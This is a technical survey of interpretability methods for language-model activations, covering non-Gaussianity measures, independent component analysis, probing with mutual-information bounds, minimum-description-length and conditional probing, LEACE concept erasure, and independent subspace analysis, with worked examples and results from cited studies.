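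If activation vectors vary in length, most of their projections look like a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, according to *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011). Such a mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian, so a random direction can look selective merely because some activations are longer than others.

### Negentropy and excess kurtosis

As a formula, negentropy (the shortfall below the Gaussian maximum) is

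J(X) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − h(X)

It is zero only for a Gaussian. Rescaling the variable does not change it, because both terms rise or fall by the same amount.

In the earlier example, dimension A (Gaussian noise) had higher entropy than dimension B (the answer to a yes/no question) even after both were rescaled to unit variance, at 2.05 bits compared with −0.28 bits. Negentropy ranks B above A, since A has a negentropy of 0 and B has 2.05 − (−0.28) = 2.33 bits.

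Negentropy is hard to compute because it requires an estimate of the density. *Excess kurtosis* needs only an average of fourth powers:

κ = E[(X − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

Here μ is the mean. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, positive for most distributions with heavy tails, and negative for flat distributions and for two clusters of equal size. It cannot go below −2, and B's value is −1.96, so a search has to cover both negative and positive values.

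Kurtosis also shows how fast mixing hides a feature. A binary feature that is on for 1% of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 95. An equally weighted sum of 768 independent features like this has an excess kurtosis of 95/768, or about 0.12.

Neither measure is a substitute for mutual information. For two clusters of equal width, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, give a formula that reduces to

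κ = pqΔ⁴(1 − 6pq) / (v + pqΔ²)²

where p and q are the shares of inputs in the two clusters, Δ is the distance between them and v is the variance within each. The table applies it to dimension B, changing only how common "yes" is.

| Share of "yes" answers | MI with the answer | Negentropy | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.33 bits | −1.96 |
| 21.1% | 0.74 bits | 2.30 bits | 0 |
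| 1% | 0.08 bits | 1.07 bits | 61 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.23 bits | 81 |

At 21.1%, the dimension still determines the answer perfectly, but its kurtosis is the same as a Gaussian's. Kurtosis is highest in the last row, where the dimension carries the least information. A search for high kurtosis therefore tends to find dimensions that detect rare things.

Outliers have a similar effect. The coordinate with massive activations in the earlier example has an excess kurtosis of about 495 and a negentropy of 5.5 bits. It would rank far above B on both measures, although it indicates little more than the start of a text.

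Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, recommend a compromise that is quick to compute and less sensitive to outliers. It replaces the fourth power with a function G that grows slowly, such as the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, and compares its average with the average for a standard Gaussian variable ν:

J(y) is roughly proportional to (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

A value of 10 contributes about 9.3 to this average, compared with 10,000 to an average of fourth powers.

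### Independent component analysis

A researcher needs a set of directions to describe a whole layer. The usual first step is *whitening*, which subtracts the mean, projects the activations onto the PCA directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, and any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The researcher must still choose how to rotate the axes, and variance can't be used to make that choice.

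Let z be the whitened activation and y = Wz its coordinates after a rotation W. Rotation does not change the joint entropy, so

TC(y) = Σ h(yᵢ) − h(z)

The last term is the same for every rotation. The rotation that minimises the sum of the separate entropies therefore also minimises the total correlation. Since each yᵢ has a variance of 1, its entropy is 2.05 − J(yᵢ) bits, and the same rotation maximises the summed negentropy. Finding it is called *independent component analysis* (ICA), and the new coordinates are the components. (One can also minimise total correlation between larger subspaces instead of single directions.)

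In the example, the unit-variance versions of A and B have entropies that sum to 2.05 − 0.28 = 1.77 bits. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two mixtures with entropies of about 2.03 bits each, which sum to 4.07 bits, so the total correlation is 2.30 bits. Both mixtures are nearly Gaussian, with a negentropy of only about 0.01 bits. Rotating back reduces the total correlation to zero and recovers the answer in one coordinate. ICA can find that angle without being given the question.

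ICA has several limits even with unlimited data:

- It cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another. Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. A single Gaussian source, such as A, causes no difficulty.
- It does not determine a component's sign, scale or position in the order. No component comes first, as the highest-variance direction does in PCA, and a large negative score can be as meaningful as a large positive one.
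- It returns at most as many components as there are dimensions. In the earlier case of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, it could return only two directions.

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that the recovered sources are ambiguous only in sign, scale, order and a constant shift if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing matrix is square and invertible. The proof does not require non-zero kurtosis, so the 21.1% case above is a problem for algorithms that use kurtosis, but not for ICA in general.

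Barez and colleagues say the theory behind ICA may not apply to activations, because features in a language model may not be independent and because superposition would give them more directions than ICA can return. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if the theory does not apply, the algorithm still returns the directions that projection pursuit would find. These directions may be useful, but they are not guaranteed to correspond to separate sources.

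### The FastICA algorithm

FastICA is the most common algorithm for ICA. To find one component of the whitened data z, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction w.
2. Compute w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, where g is the derivative of G and g′ is the derivative of g. If G is the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, g is the hyperbolic tangent.
3. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.
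4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until w stops changing, apart from its sign.

For Gaussian data, the two averages in step 2 cancel, so the update favors no direction for w. The algorithm has no step size to tune. To find many components, it updates all the directions together and makes them orthogonal again after each round, since otherwise several could converge to the same component.

Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, ran FastICA on Llama 3 activations for 250,000 words. They first used PCA to reduce the vectors to 512 or 1,024 dimensions, from 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o then named each component from 30 words at one end of its range. Of 512 components in the larger model, more than 20 corresponded to particular languages and more than 40 to programming. These counts are approximate because some names were too general.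 PCA may also have discarded low-variance directions that mattered. Musil and Mareček warn that ICA always returns as many components as requested, so some may contain only noise.

### Fitting ICA to every layer

Early comparisons found that ICA was no more interpretable than SAEs. In *ICA Lens* (June 2026), Liu and Han blamed this partly on standard software that often fails on language-model activations. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million residual-stream activations per layer, and made three changes.

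The first change, row normalisation, rescales every activation to length 1 before centring and whitening. This reduces the influence of massive activations and of differences in length, but it discards any information the length carried.

Liu and Han also relaxed the rule for accepting a fit. FastICA normally stops only when every component has settled, so one oscillating component can cause a whole layer to fail. If the strict rule fails, they accept the layer if the 95th percentile of the components' movement is below the threshold. In GPT-2 Small, up to 38 of the 768 components may then still be moving. The software keeps these but marks them as unstable.

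If a layer still fails, the pipeline halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers each combination accepted, before any reduction in the number of components.

| Activations | Strict rule | Strict rule with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Row-normalised | 8 | 10 |

The rise from 2 to 8 reflects better convergence. The further rise to 10 comes from accepting fits that have not quite converged. The benefit of normalisation also depended on the sample. With 100,000 activations, the strict rule accepted seven layers with or without normalisation.

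### Real structure or noise

Convergence is not evidence that the components are real. With only 1,000 activations, the strict rule accepted nine of the 12 normalised layers, one more than with a million. Yet even 1,000 samples of pure noise in 768 dimensions have directions that look far from Gaussian.

Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) explain in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* that whether all projections of Gaussian noise look Gaussian depends on the ratio of samples to dimensions. They all do when there are far more samples than dimensions, but some do not when the two numbers are comparable. Grozavescu and Girolami give an extreme case: when there are about as many noise dimensions as samples, some direction splits the sample into two perfectly tight groups of equal size, although it carries no signal. Checking that direction on fresh data shows that it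 is spurious but does not find the right one.

A million activations are enough to rule out noise as the explanation for most of Liu and Han's components. In a million samples of Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, a direction that points at one sample gives that sample a value of about 28, which raises the direction's excess kurtosis to about 0.6. With 2,000 dimensions, roughly the number in the two larger models, the excess kurtosis would be about 4. Most of the 150 components they sampled for labelling had an excess kurtosis above 10. The calculation assumes independent samples, but token positions from the same text are not independent.

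Liu and Han compared the ICA components with random directions and with the decoder directions of public SAEs (the dᵢ in the earlier formula). Random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models, SAE directions had higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. The ICA result is unsurprising, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training rewards sparse features, not kurtosis, yet still produced directions unusually far from Gaussian.

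### What the components respond to

Liu and Han sampled 50 settled components per model and labelled each using its highest-scoring examples and test prompts. They gave 127 of the 150 components a high-confidence label, 8 medium and 7 low, and found the other 8 unclear. One GPT-2 component responds to the word "after". It scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and −1.0 on the same sentence with "when" in place of "after". Other components respond to video-game discussion, Turkish text, or a reference back to one of two alternatives.

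The annotators wrote the labels themselves and labelled only the side of each component with the strongest example. A second annotator wrote new test prompts for the 127 high-confidence labels, and judged 121 to be supported and 6 partly supported. This check is useful, but the second annotator could see the original labels. Liu and Han report no labels produced in the same way for random directions or SAE features, so the 127 labels have no baseline.

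Their full list of components does suggest that kurtosis is related to interpretability. Only one of the ten components with an excess kurtosis between −1.2 and 1.2 received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. Some of the ten may be the noise components that Musil and Mareček warned about.

Only one component in the sample had negative excess kurtosis, and its meaning was unclear. A direction like B, with two clusters of equal size, would have an excess kurtosis near −2. Such directions may be rare in these models, or ICA may have missed them. In either case, a researcher looking for a balanced property, such as whether a statement is true, is unlikely to find it among the components with the highest kurtosis.

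Components with higher kurtosis also tend to need less context to become active. For each component, Liu and Han started from a token where it was active and measured how many tokens of context, counting back from there, the model needed for the component to become prominent again. They tested up to 11 tokens and averaged over about 20 examples per component. The rank correlation between this number and kurtosis was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The "after" component needs only the word itself and has an excess kurtosis of 298, whereas a component for cryptography needs 4.4 tokens on average and has an excess kurtosis of 5.4. Components that need little context are easier to label because the trigger is visible in every example, so the link between kurtosis and interpretability may partly reflect how simple the components are.

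A Gaussian direction may still be meaningful. Meckes notes that data sometimes look nearly Gaussian for a reason other than averaging. If a model stored a continuous quantity whose values followed a bell curve, every method in this section would rank that quantity's direction last.

### Comparison with PCA and SAEs

Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, selects the few features that best separate one class of texts from the others, such as world news from other news, and trains a probe on those features alone. ICA components gave consistently better accuracy than PCA components and were competitive with public SAEs. This supports the view that distance from Gaussian is a better guide to useful directions than variance. The benchmark used labels to select the features, so the result does not show that kurtosis alone would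 have found them.

The other test removes the features most associated with one class and measures how much more this degrades the probe for that class than the probes for other classes. ICA did better than the SAEs when a small or medium number of features were removed, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it at larger numbers. An SAE has thousands more features, and removing a given number of ICA components takes out a much larger share of the activation than removing the same number of SAE features. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings. It also measures damage to probes rather than to the model's answers, so it does not show that the model uses the components.

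ICA and SAEs find partly the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Among the components they had labelled, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, and individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. For comparison, the nearest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. For the lowest, median and highest match in each model, they then checked whether the SAE feature was active on the text where the ICA component was strongest. It was inactive in all three of the lowest matches and active in the other six.

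In one example sentence, SAE features mostly responded to single words, while ICA components often stayed active over a longer span. One ICA component, for finance, responded to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

ICA needs far less data than an SAE. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, used between 4 and 16 billion training tokens, whereas an ICA fit uses a million activations. A researcher can therefore refit ICA for a new model or dataset and train SAEs only for the layers that look worth the extra training.

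## Finding the dimensions that carry a given property

A search without labels finds directions that stand out statistically, and the researcher must then work out what each one means. When labels for a property are available, such as the tense of each verb, the researcher can search directly for the dimensions that carry it. The researcher trains a probe to predict the label, measures how well it does on different sets of dimensions, and keeps the best set.

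### How a probe's errors bound mutual information

Let p(y | x) be the true probability of label y given the values x of the chosen dimensions, and let q(y | x) be the probability that the probe gives it. The probe's *log loss* is the average of −log₂ q(y | x) over labelled examples. It splits into two parts:

E[−log₂ q(y | x)] = E[−log₂ p(y | x)] + E[log₂ (p(y | x) / q(y | x))]

The part with p alone is the conditional entropy H(Y | X). The remaining part is the average *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The log loss is therefore at least H(Y | X), which gives a lower bound on MI:

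I(X; Y) ≥ H(Y) − log loss

In the earlier example, the unreliable friend reports a coin toss correctly 90% of the time, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. Suppose a probe predicts the toss from the report and always favours the side the friend named.

| Probability given to the named side | Accuracy | Log loss | Estimated MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 90% | 0.68 bits | 0.32 bits |
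| 99.99% | 90% | 1.33 bits | −0.33 bits |

All three probes make the same guesses, but an overconfident probe's errors sharply lower its estimate. A negative estimate means the probe did worse than one that ignored the activations and always gave a probability of 50%. The dimensions may still hold information.

The loss has to be measured on held-out examples because a large enough probe can memorise its training labels, even random ones. Its training loss would then make the dimensions appear to carry all the information about the label. A held-out estimate can still exceed the true MI by chance if the test set is small.

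### Searching for the best set

An activation with 768 dimensions has about 10⁷⁹ subsets of size 50. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find it.

*Greedy search* is the usual compromise. The researcher trains a probe on each of the 768 dimensions and keeps the best dimension, then pairs it with each of the other 767, trains a probe on each pair, keeps the best pair, and so on. Finding 50 dimensions this way takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. At one minute per probe, that is almost 26 days for a single property. Greedy search can also miss dimensions that are informative only in combination, such as the rotated pair C and D in the earlier example.

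Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, made greedy search affordable with a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of the label, such as "past" or "present", they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the activations of words with that value. Bayes' rule then turns the Gaussians into a prediction:

p(v | x) = p(x | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(x | u) p(u)

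Here p(v) is how common the value is, and the sum runs over all values u.

A Gaussian fitted over many dimensions gives the Gaussian over any subset of them without retraining. If the mean for past-tense verbs is (1, 5, 0), then the mean on dimensions 1 and 3 is (1, 0), and deleting the second row and column of the full covariance matrix gives their covariance matrix. The Gaussian for one label value in 768 dimensions has 296,064 parameters, often too many to estimate reliably from the data, so the researchers added a prior that keeps the covariance matrix well behaved.

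They applied the method to grammatical properties such as tense, number, case and gender in 36 languages. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT, which represents each word in its context, with fastText, which gives a word the same 300-dimensional vector in every sentence. For each property, they fitted the Gaussians on training data, selected 50 dimensions on validation data and measured the result on test data. The experiments took less than three days in total on one GPU.

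On average, adding dimensions helped little beyond about 35 of BERT's 768, or about 10 for fastText. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also divided each MI estimate by the label's entropy, so that 1 means the dimensions determine the label completely. With two dimensions, this normalised MI averaged 0.306 for fastText, about twice the figure for BERT. With 50, the difference was only 0.053. Normalised MI was more informative than accuracy. On Latin, for example, the probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the normalised MI was roughly zero.

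The count of 35 depends on the basis. A linear probe for a yes/no property uses a single direction, its weight vector, even if that vector has non-zero entries in hundreds of coordinates. Dimension selection therefore shows how well a property aligns with the coordinate axes, not how many directions it spans.

### Why estimates fall as dimensions are added

Adding a dimension can never lower the true MI, since an observer could ignore the extra dimension. But the Gaussian probe's estimates fell beyond a certain number of dimensions, because the KL term grew faster than the information.

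This happens because many activations do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the probe has fitted a Gaussian with mean 0 to each, with standard deviation 1 for the first class and 2 for the second. If an outlier from the first class has a value of 20, the probe gives the correct class a probability of about 2⁻²¹⁵, which adds 215 bits to the total loss. Each extra dimension can introduce more errors like this. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the highest estimate for any subset of the selected dimensions. This is a valid lower bound, but a curve may level off because the probe has got worse, even if the added dimensions carry more information.

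In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a linear classifier trained to work with missing dimensions. At each training step, they drew random subsets of dimensions, set the others to zero, and adjusted the classifier to predict the label from what remained. The same weights then worked for any subset, which made greedy search practical again. They call the subset a *latent variable* because the model treats it as unobserved and averages over its possible values. In the best-performing version, the training procedure draws the subset's size and then its members, with probabilities that it also learns.

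They compared probes on randomly chosen dimensions of multilingual BERT, using 29 language-property pairs, such as English and number. For six of the pairs, they also trained a new probe for every subset, which is slow but gives the tightest bound. The table shows average normalised MI.

| Probe | 10 dimensions | 50 | 100 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 29 pairs | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −414 | −1,067 |
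| Latent-variable, 29 pairs | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Latent-variable, 6 pairs | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Retrained each time, 6 pairs | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The Gaussian probe averaged −1,067 with a standard deviation of 2,420, so a few pairs probably account for most of that average. It was often more accurate than the latent-variable probe, which confirms that the problem was overconfidence. It also gave slightly tighter bounds on small sets of well-chosen dimensions. The latent-variable probe is more dependable on larger sets, but it recovers less than retraining does because it shares one set of weights. At 50 dimensions, it recovered 0.21, compared with 0.36 for retraining.

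In the last row, a hundred dimensions chosen at random carried 0.52, well over half of what the full activation did. The count of 35 therefore does not mean that BERT's grammatical information is confined to a few special dimensions. Greedy search finds a small set that is sufficient, but many other sets would do nearly as well.

### Information in the activation or skill in the probe?

A probe's high accuracy does not prove that the network encodes the property, because the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with *control tasks*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained a probe to predict it. Since the tags followed no grammatical rule, the probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined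 *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

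In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound on MI, so anyone estimating MI should use the best probe available. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

Their argument implies that BERT's activations for a sentence carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. Processing can't add information about a label, and it doesn't remove any if every sentence produces different activations. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT. Dimension selection has the same problem because, as explained earlier, a perfect probe would rate almost all directions as equally informative.

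Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore context and so cannot carry more information about a word's part of speech than BERT's activations. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained after seeing the fastText vector and 0.23 after seeing BERT's activation. But the estimated MI was higher for BERT in only five of 11 languages. In Turkish, it was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText, which is impossible for the true MI. The researchers concluded that the field needed a definition of how easy information is to extract.

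Another weakness of control tasks is the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the activation. Each label depends only on the word, so an activation that encodes the word also determines the label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model to predict the tags itself. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested otherwise.

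Control tasks are still useful for ruling out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations would succeed when patched. Early positions succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen, so position alone cannot explain the results.

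### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provided a definition of the kind that Pimentel and colleagues wanted. They replaced the unlimited observer of information theory with a stated family of probes, V. *Usable information*, or V-information, is the reduction in loss that the best probe in the family can achieve:

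I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss of any probe in V, and H_V(Y) is the lowest expected log loss without access to X. Usable information equals MI if V contains every possible function, and is at most MI if V is smaller. Usable information is never negative if V allows probes to ignore their input.

Encryption shows how usable information differs from MI. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same MI with the message's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Decryption increases usable information without increasing MI. Similarly, a network's layers can make a property easier to read without adding information that was not in the input.

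The choice of family can completely determine the result. Suppose a coordinate stores the answer to a yes/no question in its magnitude. It equals +3 or −3 for yes and +1 or −1 for no, and all four values are equally common.

| Probe | How it uses the value x | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | score = wx + b | 0 bits |
| One Gaussian per answer | standard deviations of 3 and 1, both with mean 0 | 0.66 bits |
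| Quadratic | score = wx² + b | 1 bit |

A linear probe that predicts yes at +3 must predict no at −3, so its best fit gives x no weight. The quadratic probe separates yes from no by whether x² is above or below 5. The Gaussian probe also uses x², but it computes its probabilities from bell curves fitted to data that are not bell-shaped, so its predictions are less confident than they could be. A researcher would rank this coordinate last with a linear probe and first with a quadratic one.

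No neutral family of probes settles such disagreements. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property, which has to be chosen for reasons outside the theory. For example, an engineer who plans to monitor a model with a linear classifier should measure linear information. In tests on modern language models in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), nonlinear probes extracted more information than linear ones about which dictionary word an activation represents, but part of the gain came from memorisation.

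Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues proved that for sufficiently simple families, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N examples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, compared with about a thousand times as much for MI in ten dimensions, as mentioned earlier. The estimate still covers only the information available to a probe. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes this from causal use.

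### Counting the effort of learning the probe

Usable information depends on the best probe in the family but not on how hard that probe is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also measure that difficulty. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Alice needs few bits for labels to which the probe assigns high probability, but Bob must also obtain the probe to decode them.

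In the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob both train the same probe, from the same random starting point, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, at a cost equal to the probe's log loss.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until Bob has every label.

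Suppose a researcher trains probes on two sets of dimensions, P and Q, to predict 1,000 yes/no labels. Both probes end with a loss of 0.1 bits per label, but the probe on P learns faster.

| Labels | Bits with set P | Bits with set Q |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Next 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Last 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 250 | 370 |

The final loss is identical, but the description length is shorter for P. Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, with less precision for weights whose exact values matter less. Both codes led to the same conclusions.

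Description length separated real tasks from control tasks much better than accuracy did. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers had 97.5% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random ones. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 for sending either without a probe. On the word vectors that ELMo takes as input, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. The code lengths also changed little across ten probe sizes and designs, so the probe needs less tuning. Recent work still uses the method. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applies it to how models use information in their prompts.

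*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026), a study of reasoning in large language models, makes a related argument about a probe's capacity. If the activations contain no information about the labels, any information the probe has about them must be stored in its own weights. For example, 10,000 random yes/no labels contain 10,000 bits. A probe whose weights can store only 1,000 bits could supply at most 0.1 bits per label, which limits its accuracy to about 68%. A much higher accuracy would require information from the activations.

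The argument is sound for random labels but has two limits in practice. A few thousand labels are too few to rule out memorization, because a linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation can store about 8,000 bits at just two bits per weight. Real labels also often follow simple rules. If every statement in a dataset that contains the word "not" is false, a probe could learn that rule with very few bits, and its success would show only that the activation records the word.

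### Information beyond a baseline

Much of what a probe finds may already be available elsewhere, for example from the word itself. The common remedy was to train one probe on the activation and another on a baseline, such as the word's context-free vector, and subtract. Hewitt and colleagues pointed out that this can penalise an activation for dropping information that the baseline has. They proposed *conditional probing*, which compares a probe on the baseline B alone with a probe on the baseline and activation together:

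I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

Suppose the baseline provides 0.6 bits about a label, the activation provides 0.5 bits, and the two together provide 0.9 bits. Subtracting the baseline's information from the activation's gives −0.1 bits, which wrongly suggests that the activation adds nothing. Conditional probing subtracts the baseline's information from the combined total, which gives the 0.3 bits that the activation adds.

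Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, draws from context remains available much deeper in the network than subtraction had suggested. It also showed that the information lost in later layers is what the input vectors already provided. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

Greedy search with retrained probes already uses the same idea. When it adds a dimension, the drop in loss estimates how much usable information that dimension adds to those already chosen. A dimension that duplicates an earlier choice therefore scores near zero, even if it would have scored highly alone.

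*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends conditional probing by adding a ceiling. The floor is how well one can predict the property from information the researcher has declared uninteresting, and the ceiling is how well one can predict it from the full input. If the floor is 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.65, a score of 0.60 covers two-thirds of the range between them. If the floor is 0.59 and the ceiling is 1, the same score covers only about 2% of the range.

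### Erasing a property for linear probes only

An edit to the activations can remove all usable information for one family of probes and leave plenty for another. Belrose et al. (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear probes have no usable information about a label exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. If every activation is replaced with the mean of its class, a linear probe's average scores within each class stay the same, and because log loss is a convex function of the scores, the average loss cannot rise. If the class means are equal, the replaced activations are all identical, and the probe can do no better than predict the overall frequency of each class. Equal means are therefore enough to ensure that it can do no better on the original activations either.

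LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. It works as follows:

1. Whiten the activations, as for ICA.
2. Find the directions along which the whitened activations covary with the label. For a yes/no label there is at most one, which runs between the two class means.
3. Take the part of each whitened activation along those directions, undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

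In the earlier example, dimension A held noise and dimension B held the answer as +1 or −1. LEACE would set B to a constant and leave A unchanged, so no probe could recover the answer. But LEACE would not change the coordinate that stores an answer in its magnitude, because both classes already have a mean of zero there. A quadratic probe could still recover the full bit from that coordinate.

Earlier methods removed far more dimensions than necessary. *Iterative nullspace projection* trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats. On part-of-speech tags in BERT, it had deleted 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to delete only 17. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer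 predict gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. This raised LLaMA 30B's loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, whereas erasing random subspaces of the same size made no difference. This suggests that the model relies on the erased directions, although the random baseline is weak because a small random subspace usually contains little of the activation's variance.

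The mathematics also covers some forms of *steering*, in which engineers change a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proved that removing a concept direction by steering is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean and are white. Language model activations usually meet neither condition, so ordinary steering may leave some linear information behind or distort the activations more than necessary.

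Even for linear probes, the guarantee applies only to the dataset as a whole and not to each group within it, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Suppose the activations' component along some direction is +1 for women and −1 for men among nurses, and the reverse among surgeons, with equal numbers in all four groups. The overall means for women and men are both zero, so LEACE leaves the direction untouched. A linear probe trained only on nurses would then identify gender perfectly.

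The paper also notes that a linear score can rank one class above the other more often than chance even when the class means are equal. If a direction always has the value 0 for one class, and has the value +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise for the other class, both means are zero and a linear probe's log loss cannot improve on guessing. But the value is higher for the second class in 75% of comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A researcher who checks an erasure by AUROC could therefore conclude that it failed even though the theorem's guarantee holds.

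Erasing a label so that no family of probes can recover it would be much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that doing this without destroying other information is impractical unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the label in something like an encrypted form, which would be as hard to remove as to read.

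## Splitting the whole space into independent subspaces without labels

ICA finds single directions that are as independent as possible, but some properties may need several dimensions. For example, if a network stores the day of the week as a position on a circle, the circle's two coordinates depend on each other however one rotates them. *Independent subspace analysis* allows for such properties by rotating the activation space and splitting it into blocks of several dimensions that are as independent of one another as possible. The dimensions inside a block may depend on one another in any way. The method needs no labels and assigns every dimension of the layer to a block.

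*Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances* (Póczos and Lőrincz, 2005) estimated the entropy of each block from the distances between neighbouring samples. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) ran ordinary ICA first and then grouped the components that were still dependent, so the block sizes did not have to be known in advance. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (Pál, Póczos and Szepesvári, 2010) recovered six three-dimensional sources in this way from 2,000 samples of an 18-dimensional mixture. These results do not show whether neural network activations contain such blocks.

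### Features with more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature because they are independent, and a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, could form one because no two breeds are active together. A position on a circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are dependent however the axes are rotated, and no single line contains a substantial share of the points.

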